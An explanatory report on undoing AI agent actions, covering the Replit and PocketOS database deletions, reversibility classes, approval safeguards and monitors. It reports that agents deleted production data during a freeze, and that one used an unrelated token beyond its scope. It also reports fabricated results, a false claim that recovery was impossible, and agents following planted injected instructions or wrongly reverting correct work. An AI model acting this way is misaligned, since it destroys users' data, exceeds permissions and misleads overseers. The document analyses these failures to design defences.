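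The experiment would need many more people than studies in this field usually have. If 60% of one group and 50% of the other noticed the visible error, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Showing each person several errors would reduce that number, but too many would make participants more suspicious than they would be at home.

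The ratings could not replace the count of errors. In Yan's experiment, people reported high control under all three permission systems, even though they approved a large share of the assistant's overreach. If the undo group felt less responsible but caught just as many errors, the concern would be who apologises to the colleagues, not whether the bookings are right. If the group felt fully responsible but caught fewer errors, designers could not rely on a feeling of ownership to keep users watchful.

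## Two deleted databases: Replit and PocketOS

A user who notices an agent's mistake at once may still be unable to undo it. Users can restore deleted data only if there is a copy that the deletion could not reach, and they know about the copy and can use it. In 2025 and 2026, AI agents deleted the databases of two companies, SaaStr and PocketOS. Both companies got their data back after their founders had believed it was gone.

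### Replit, July 2025

Replit runs a website where people build and host software with an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which supports and funds software entrepreneurs, was using Replit to build an app for his company. Lemkin began posting about the work on 11 July 2025, according to Gil, a journalist at Gizmodo. SFist (2025) reported that he had told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it. He had also declared a freeze, during which nothing in the live system was supposed to change.

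On 18 July, Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the entire database during the freeze. Fortune (2025) reported that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry adds that the agent reportedly fabricated test results and data.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll back the deletion, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and reverses changes to its database. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin eventually tried the rollback despite the agent's advice and got his data back. A copy had survived the deletion, but the agent's false answer delayed its use.

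Lemkin could easily have given up and started rebuilding the database by hand. An agent can answer a question about recovery without checking which copies exist, yet it is the obvious place to ask because it is already open on the screen and has a record of what it just did. This supports Vanlightly's advice to provide recovery controls that work without the agent. Even a successful rollback can lose work, because Replit's version discards everything that changed after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits.

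Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered Lemkin a refund and promised better rollback. He also promised to separate the development database, which programmers use for testing, from the production database that the live app uses. PocketOS already had a separate environment for testing, but its agent deleted the production data anyway.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with the hosting company Railway. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent in Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a version of the system used for testing. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Crane, described how the agent had deleted the company's production data in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

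The agent found that some login credentials did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit in which Railway stores data. To do this it needed an access token, which works like a password for software, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. The agent deleted the production volume with a single request, which Crane wrote took nine seconds.

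The backups Crane knew about were on the same volume. Railway's documentation page *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The latest copy he could find elsewhere was three months old. He alerted Railway publicly within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

On Saturday morning, people came to collect their rental cars, and the businesses had no record of them. Three months of reservations and new accounts were missing. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were still being charged although their accounts no longer existed, and he expected fixing this to take weeks.

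### What Railway recovered

Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) quotes him as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored it within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper also said it took 30 minutes, but he counted from when his team connected with Crane. Crane's first post had already quoted a reply from Cooper, so the 30 minutes covers only the repair. PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days.

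The early reports of lasting loss matched what Crane knew on Saturday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) updated the site's earlier story, reporting that Railway had restored the data "apparently in full". It shows Crane's announcement dated Monday, 27 April, perhaps because of a time zone difference.

Railway published its explanation on the Tuesday. Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, even for customers who have not set up backups. The agent's request had also made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable on Railway's website. Neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper said clearly which backups Railway had used.

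| | Did a copy exist? | Did it survive the deletion? | Could the user find and use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's checkpoint | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the agent told him otherwise |
| PocketOS's backups on the volume | Yes | Unclear | No, they appeared to be gone |
| Railway's disaster backups | Yes | Yes | No, he needed Railway's help |

Another customer had less luck after making the same kind of deletion request on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) reported meaning to remove a duplicate volume but choosing the one with the production data, and asked whether Railway had its own backup. An employee answered that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

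Abdelwahab's description suggests that Railway kept disaster backups for every customer at the time, so it may have had a copy of this data. The employee may not have known about it, or the company may not have offered it for this kind of mistake. Crane reached the chief executive after a public post that drew more than 6.8 million views within days. Most customers cannot count on reaching the chief executive, so a backup that only the hosting company can restore is of limited use unless its support staff know when to offer it.

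### Who took responsibility

Replit had supplied both the agent and the database, so Masad had no other company to blame. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. Lemkin accepted that every tool has flaws but asked how anyone could use this one for a live business if it ignored orders.

At PocketOS, the agent, the language model and the database came from three different companies. Crane blamed Cursor for an agent that broke its own safety rules, and Railway for deleting data without confirmation, storing backups with the original data and issuing tokens with too much power. He left Anthropic's share of the responsibility for a later post. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

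Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions to reach an old part of Railway's system. Abdelwahab conceded more, writing that Railway had not made it obvious which kind of token to choose and that the easiest choice gave more access than the work required.

Crane and Railway also disagreed about whether customers could have limited the token. Crane wrote that every token had full access. Abdelwahab listed narrower ones, including tokens for a single project or for one environment within it. A token limited to the staging environment should have protected the production data. But Crane was partly right, because none of the ordinary tokens on Abdelwahab's list was limited to one kind of operation, such as managing web addresses.

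Crane said less about his own company's part. PocketOS had left a powerful token where an agent could read it and had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. He said he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. "I thought we were protected," he told ABC News a few days later.

Crane's main evidence against Cursor was a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. Such statements are weak evidence of why an agent acted. The rules and the deletion are real, but the agent wrote its explanation afterwards, when Crane asked for one. Replit's agent also dramatically admitted fault, and it was wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his data.

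### Would prior approval have stopped the deletions?

Lemkin had told the agent to get his approval first, but no software enforced that instruction. A program that blocked changes to the database until he approved them would probably have prevented the deletion, because he had declared a freeze and would have had good reason to refuse any request.

An approval prompt might not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. The agent's command contained the word "volumeDelete" and the volume's alphanumeric ID, but nothing to show that the volume held production data. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A hurried reviewer could have made the same guess, though an attentive one might have stopped the command because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

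Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as one sent by text message or email. This would have worked even though the agent bypassed the normal controls, because Railway would have asked for it before carrying out the request. The message would need to be specific, since "Delete the production database, last changed one minute ago?" would have alarmed Crane far more than "Delete volume 3d2c42fb?"

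A vague confirmation question would have done little to help antjanlaban, who meant to delete a volume but picked the wrong one. A delay before permanent deletion could have helped both customers.

### Forty-eight hours before permanent deletion

Railway already had such a delay, but only for deletions through its website. Abdelwahab describes the process in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. When someone deletes a volume, the system checks that the person is an administrator and, if the account is set up for it, asks for a second proof of identity. It then emails the administrators and waits 48 hours before permanently deleting the volume. If one of them cancels in that time, the system restores the volume.

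Software that sent requests directly to Railway skipped these steps. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* had warned that a deletion would permanently remove the volume and all its data, but the agent, by its own account, had not read the documentation. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to these requests, as its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May. According to Abdelwahab, the company also began delaying the deletion of the backups.

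With this delay, Crane could probably have cancelled the deletion on Friday afternoon, and the rental businesses would have had their records on Saturday. He would also have learned from the email that he could recover the data. A similar message would have helped Lemkin, whose agent told him that his data could not be recovered.

The delay postpones the data's destruction but does not keep the service running. In the support thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, Railway's automated assistant explains that a volume awaiting deletion is effectively frozen. An app that depends on the volume may fail at once and stay down until somebody cancels the deletion.

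Two days is also a short undo window for a small business. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the window closes at 6 p.m. on Sunday. An owner who reads the email at 9 a.m. on Monday is 15 hours too late and needs a backup. Crane was lucky to notice within minutes. A week would cover most weekends and holidays, but Railway would have to store unwanted data for longer, and customers who delete personal information might want it gone sooner.

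Users also have to understand that the data is still there. The customer in the thread about the frozen volume tried to reach the data by attaching the volume to a service instead of using the restoration link in the email. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, Railway's software reported that meirelon's deletions had succeeded, but a volume still appeared in the list, so meirelon mistakenly assumed they had failed and kept repeating them. An agent could make the same assumption and look for another way to erase the data, perhaps one without a delay.

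One such way is to delete the contents of a database while leaving the volume in place. In May 2026, docrocket-mad reported in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that a database command had wiped out the bookings, customer records and financial data of a children's science education business. The 48-hour delay did not apply because nobody had deleted the volume. The customer, who had read about PocketOS, asked Railway to check its disaster backups. According to the reply marked as the solution, Railway's safeguards covered deleting a volume but not a valid command inside a database. Without backups of its own, the business had to try to reconstruct the data from the database's internal log.

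An agent with access to a database can issue the same command. Railway offers a protection against this called point-in-time recovery, which can return a database to any moment in a set period. According to Railway, the software continually copies the database's log of changes to storage separate from the volume that holds the original. But the customer has to switch it on before the mistake happens.

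## Sorting agent actions by whether they can be undone

Railway delayed the deletion of a volume but not a command that emptied the database inside it. Software has to recognise which actions it cannot undo before it can delay them or ask for approval. Asking for approval only before irreversible actions was the cheapest arrangement in the earlier cost comparison, but that calculation assumed the software sorted every action correctly.

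*Can You Undo It?*, a preprint from the Singapore company Two Much Labs, tests the company's own sorting method, Reversibility Classes. The method assigns every tool call to one of five classes. The examples below come from the preprint's tests with Git and SQL databases.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent | Reading which changes are ready for the next saved version | Act |
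| R1, restorable | The agent or user can put everything back exactly | Saving a new version in Git, which a reset command takes back | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable result at a limited, known cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can delete again | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the list of changes chosen for the next saved version | Ask every time |
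| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Overwriting a database record without a saved copy | Never act without explicit permission |

The difference between R1 and R2 can be tiny. In one test, the agent created a table with automatically numbered rows. Deleting the table left behind an empty internal table that the database had added for the numbering. Few users would care, but the database was not exactly as it had been before.

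If a tool call has several effects, the highest class applies, and a tool the software does not recognise counts as R4. An operator can lower a call's class by arranging for a copy to be saved. The software must confirm that the copy exists before the agent acts, and if saving fails, the original class applies.

The classes describe how well someone can reverse an action, not how much harm it does. Sending "Thanks, see you Tuesday" is R4 because nobody can unsend it, while booking a €3,000 hotel stay with a €500 cancellation fee is R2. The preprint does not offer the classes as a replacement for spending limits or judgements of severity.

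### Three requirements for exact restoration

For an action to count as R1, it must meet three requirements:

- The system has saved the earlier state in full.
- The user or agent can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Suppose an agent changes a price in an online shop. To undo the change, it needs a record of the old price, such as a log. If only the shop's manager can change the price back, the agent can't undo the change itself. If a customer has already ordered at the new price, restoring the old one does not settle what the customer owes.

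Railway's backup of the PocketOS data met the first requirement but not the second, because Crane needed Railway to restore it. By Saturday morning the third was unmet too, because customers were arriving to collect cars that the rental businesses had no record of.

### Why deleting a message does not undo it

As with the recalled list of salaries in the Outlook example, deleting a message does not change what its recipient has learned from it.

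*Can You Undo It?* therefore puts any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. An operator cannot lower that class by saving a copy, because restoring the mailbox does not change what the recipient knows. The user can sometimes make the disclosed information useless, for example by changing a password that an agent revealed, but she cannot take back whatever an intruder copied before the change.

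The scheme is less strict about notifications sent as a side effect of a change. It classes the change by whether someone can reverse it, which leaves a gap. For example, if an agent renames a calendar entry from "Catch-up" to "Redundancy meeting", the calendar may email the new title to the employee concerned. Changing the title back is easy, but she may already have read the email. The preprint acknowledges that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

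### How reliable are the labels?

The company drafted labels for 536 tools with help from AI. One of the preprint's two authors reviewed 150 of them and rated 148, and 75 of those ratings matched the draft.

| Class in the draft | Tools | Share of all tools | Tools the reviewer rated | Ratings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 62.1% | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 5.8% | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 18 | 3.4% | 16 | 5 |
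| R3 | 39 | 7.3% | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 115 | 21.5% | 34 | 30 |

Agreement was good at both ends of the scale but almost absent for R1. The reviewer put 30 of the 31 supposedly restorable tools in a higher class, including five in R4. This disagreement matters because R1 is the only class in which an agent changes something and relies on undo alone.

The review does not show which label was right. An AI system proposed 139 of the ratings and the reviewer approved them in batches, so the review was hardly an independent check. Some disagreements came from different assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it, and two companies using the same tool could reasonably differ on these.

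A tool's name is not enough to tell whether its action can be undone. For example, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored unsaved text from an editor with formatting.

Many tools already carry simpler labels. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a tool's maker can mark it as read-only or destructive. *Can You Undo It?* converted these labels into classes for 481 tools, and 118 of the results differed from its own draft classification. Using the makers' labels instead of the draft would remove the approval requirement for 20 tools and add one for 41. The labels also cannot mark an action as compensable.

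### Replaying recorded attacks

The preprint also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. In 949 of them, the agent read material containing planted malicious instructions. The attacker succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of those to a particular action.

They compared several rules for when to ask the user. The simplest rule required asking before any change but not before reading. The company's guard used the five classes and also tracked the session. Once the agent had read any data, the guard classified every action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination was on an approved list.

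| Rule | Attack actions it would have questioned, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web visits treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard's whole advantage came from treating web visits as possible leaks. A visit looks like reading, but the web address can carry information to the site. If an attacker gets the agent to open an address that ends in a customer's phone number, the site's owner receives the number. The replay shows only that the guard would have asked for approval. Nobody approved or refused anything during the replay, and participants in Yan's experiment often approved actions they should have refused.

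Sorting did not reduce the number of approval requests in harmless runs either. About 96% of the guard's requests came from simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. In each of those runs, the guard produced exactly as many requests as the rule that required approval for any change. Sorting reduces requests only when the agent makes changes that count as restorable, and these agents apparently made very few. Adding saved copies of files would have removed one request from the harmless runs and 14 from the runs with planted instructions.

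### A fifth of the tools but under 1% of the actions

The draft labels 21.5% of tools irreversible, yet Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the actions in its sample as irreversible. The figures are compatible because the first counts each tool once, however often agents use it. An agent may read files hundreds of times a day but send only two emails. If both figures described the same tools, agents would call the average irreversible tool about once for every 34 calls to the average other tool.

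The figures also measure different things. The draft labels a tool by the broadest effect it can have, so a tool that can run any command on a database is R4 even if agents mostly use it for small corrections. Anthropic had Claude judge individual calls, nearly half of them in software engineering.

The share of tools is more useful for deciding what an agent may access, since one call to a rarely used tool can do lasting damage. The share of actions gives a better estimate of how many approvals to expect, but only for similar work. In the harmless replayed runs, the guard would have flagged 1,904 of 8,761 calls (about 22%). It flagged compensable, hard-to-recover and irreversible actions, and customer service involves many of these.

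### When restoring a file erases a colleague's work

Restoring a whole file can erase a colleague's later work, just as restoring a whole database row can. If an agent rewrites the first paragraph of a report and a colleague then corrects the last, restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removes both changes. The report then matches the saved copy, so software that checks only for a match will count the undo as successful.

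*Can You Undo It?* tested three ways of restoring a file, each on four versions of a short text. The first always restored the saved copy. The second did so only if nobody had edited the file since the agent did. The third compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to determine who had made each change.

| Later edit by a colleague | Always restore the copy | Restore only an unchanged file | Compare three versions |
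|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| In another paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Stops and leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |

Stopping protects the colleague's work but leaves the agent's mistake in place until a person fixes it. No method can automatically decide what a line should contain when the agent and the colleague have both changed it.

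Git and databases had the same problem. A Git command meant to undo the agent's latest commit instead removed the colleague's newer one from the branch. Deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had since added. A more careful method for database records reversed the agent's change only if the record still held the agent's value. All these tests made one change at a time, so they do not show what happens when someone is typing during the restoration.

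### When the user changes her mind halfway through

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions in order to answer another question: how much does it cost an agent to adapt when its user changes the instructions during a task? They use four classes. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Reversible actions have an exact opposite, compensable ones have an acceptable remedy, and irreversible ones have no remedy or only a prohibitively expensive one. (Programmers usually call an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, which is also true of some actions that do change things.)

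The two schemes classify a sent email differently because they have different purposes. Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Reversibility Classes puts it in R4. If the user moves a dinner from seven to eight, a second email gives the guests the right time and the task can still succeed, but a correction can't undo the disclosure if the first email contained a guest's medical details.

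Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio for a task, written ρ:

ρ = (tools that change nothing or have an exact undo) ÷ (all tools available for the task)

Suppose an agent has three tools for reading, three for editing files with saved copies, one for email and one for payments. Six of the eight either change nothing or make changes that can be undone, a ratio of 0.75. The ratio for the 536 tools in the company's draft is 0.68 if R0 and R1 tools are counted in the numerator.

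The ratio is easy to calculate before a task starts, but it can mislead. Zhai and colleagues infer that a task of n actions will include, on average, at least (1 − ρ)·n that are costly or impossible to undo. That holds only if the agent uses the tools that take such actions at least as often as its other tools. With a ratio of 0.75, the formula predicts at least 25 such actions in a task of 100. An agent that reads 99 documents and then makes one payment takes only one such action. The difference between 21.5% of tools and 0.8% of actions suggests that uneven use is normal.

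Their central claim is that clever planning cannot remove the losses caused by an action already taken. If a new instruction conflicts with a compensable action, the remedy takes money or effort from somebody. The agent cannot fully satisfy an instruction that conflicts with an irreversible action. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is a useful reminder that even a more capable model cannot reverse some actions, such as sending an email.

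Zhai and colleagues have the agent find the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, undo everything from that action onwards, and continue from there. Going back further would discard good work, while not going back far enough would leave the conflict in place.

The rule can still undo too much. Suppose an agent books a restaurant and then a photographer, and the user decides to have a barbecue instead of going to the restaurant. The rule cancels both bookings because the agent booked the photographer after the restaurant, even though the user still wants a photographer.

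In a test with simulated tools, an agent using the rule discarded 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for one that started again from scratch. Another language model scored their results at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent that simply carried on under the new instruction scored 2.78. Runs using the rule used about 17% more text than starting again, so the rule did not save computing. Each new instruction also contradicted the first compensable action, so the test provides little evidence about conflicts that arise later in a task.

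### Drafts, holds and smaller actions

According to Zhai and colleagues, the way to reduce the unavoidable costs is to change the tools or postpone the irreversible steps. Letting an agent save a draft but not send it replaces an R4 action with a draft the user can discard. Railway's 48-hour delay likewise allowed customers to cancel a volume's deletion before it became permanent.

Postponing an action that can't be undone helps because it gives the user more time to change her mind. Suppose a task has 20 steps and she is equally likely to change her mind after any of the first 19. If the agent sends an announcement at step 5, 15 of those 19 moments come too late to stop it, but none do if the agent sends it at step 20.

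When an agent has to take an irreversible action, it can start on a small scale. Before emailing a new price list to 2,000 customers, it could send the list to 20 and wait an hour. If the list has the wrong currency, only 20 people need a correction. A trial batch is much less useful when each email contains different information, because 20 correct emails are weak evidence that the other 1,980 are correct.

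Spending limits work in a similar way, but they have to cover the total. An agent limited to £100 per payment can still spend £3,000 in 30 payments.

### Approval tied to what the reviewer saw

Some irreversible actions can't be held as drafts or made small enough to be safe, so they still need prior approval. But an agent can change its work after a person has approved it. For example, after a programmer reviews and approves a proposed change to a company's software, the agent might edit another file before adding the whole change to the official version. The log would correctly show that she approved the change, even though she never saw the later edit.

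Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a separate program that holds the access key for the final action. When the reviewer decides, the system records the evidence on her screen and a digital fingerprint of the work she approved. Before acting, the program checks four conditions:

- The steps the agent actually took included the required approval.
- The reviewer decided under the version of the rules that applies to this action.
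- The fingerprint of the work still matches.
- Any reuse of an earlier approval, or any automatic rule, meets the conditions set for it.

In the example, the fingerprint no longer matches at ten past two, so the program does not proceed and the programmer has to look again. She would have to do so even if the agent had corrected only a comma.

The design fails if the agent can find another key, as the PocketOS agent did when it used a token from an unrelated file. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding agents often run commands with the user's own access, so a company would first have to move the powerful keys out of the agent's reach.

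Parts of the design were tested on 271,035 public records of code review, translation and writing assistance, but not in a working company. Reusing a past decision when the circumstances were identical would let the system skip 0.9% of code reviews, 16.8% of translation reviews and 72% of decisions on writing suggestions. For the writing suggestions, about 38% of the reused decisions differed from what the person had decided, so even apparently identical circumstances were a poor guide to what people wanted.

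An automatic rule did worse. It skipped review for short translations that seemed low-risk, and about 63% of the skipped reviews would have ended in a different decision. The records made it possible to trace those disagreements to the rule. They can also show what information a reviewer was given, but not whether she understood it.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

A reviewer may see the exact action and still miss what is wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Following hidden instructions in a supplier's note, the agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. Each step looks acceptable because the user allowed the agent to read the invoices, create files and email the auditor,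 but together the steps would send the auditor the details the user had said to leave out.

Sorting these actions by reversibility helps only partly. Reading the invoices is R0, creating a private file is usually R1, and sending the file is R4. The software would request approval before sending the file, but the reason to refuse is in the earlier steps.

The proposed solution is a monitor that records where each file's contents came from. When the agent creates report.csv, the monitor records that the file derives from the invoice rows. A list of totals also derives from those rows, so the monitor also has to account for how the agent made the file. Before the agent sends anything, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's instructions and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

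Eighty volunteers judged requests like this one, 20 with each of four approval screens. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
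| The same facts, arranged around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The last screen's advantage over the full log is less certain. It was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

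Letting the monitor block actions by itself had a larger effect. In 120 runs with planted instructions, one agent carried out a forbidden action 52 times without the block and 6 times with it. The block also reduced the number of harmless tasks the agent completed from 104 to 100 out of 120. When the monitor could not see everything the agent did, it blocked many actions as "unknown", and the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 76.7%.

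### When undoing is the mistake

Restoring an earlier state is also an action, and an agent may do it for a bad reason. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when someone wrongly blames their finished work for a problem. In each of 365 tasks, the work was correct and the files explained why, but the fact that would disprove the accusation was somewhere the agent could not look, such as a partner company's system. The agent should have left the work alone and asked for the missing evidence.

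In one task, a project's history showed that an earlier clean-up had removed seven automatically generated files, as the project's rules required. A message then claimed that auditors needed them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the rules but restored all seven files anyway, and kept checking until the project matched its state before the clean-up. It restored the files without error, but the decision to remove them had been correct. Under Reversibility Classes, restoring files in a private project could count as R1, so the agent could do it and tell the user afterwards.

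Mao and colleagues ran 14 models in Claude Code and found that agents damaged correct work in anywhere from 12.5% of runs (Claude Sonnet 5) to about 60% (MiniMax-M2.7). Agents sometimes did damage even when they knew the relevant facts. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that a website's security certificate had no replacement, but still removed the certificate's setting, which cut off secure access to the site.

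They then tried three safeguards with two models, each running in four agent programs. The first was a written rule that the agent must not reverse verified work without new evidence it could check. The second was a software gate that blocked rollbacks, deletions and similar actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed again. The third applied the same gate only when the recent conversation suggested that the agent was accepting blame or ignoring evidence.

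| Safeguard | Runs in which the agent damaged correct work |
|---|---|
| None | 41.89% |
| Written rule | 13.15% |
| Gate on every such action | 11.91% |
| Gate only after warning signs | 10.82% |

Mao and colleagues call the second safeguard an irreversible-action gate, but it also stops rollbacks that someone could easily reverse. It therefore protects finished work from being undone hastily, which a gate based only on the five classes might allow. The written rule did nearly as well and needs no special software, though an agent can ignore a written rule, as Lemkin's agent did.

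Every accusation in the test was false, so a gate that blocked all reversals would have looked perfect. In ordinary use, some complaints are correct and the work needs to be undone. The experiment did not measure how often the gate would delay such repairs, or how much harm the original mistakes would do in the meantime.
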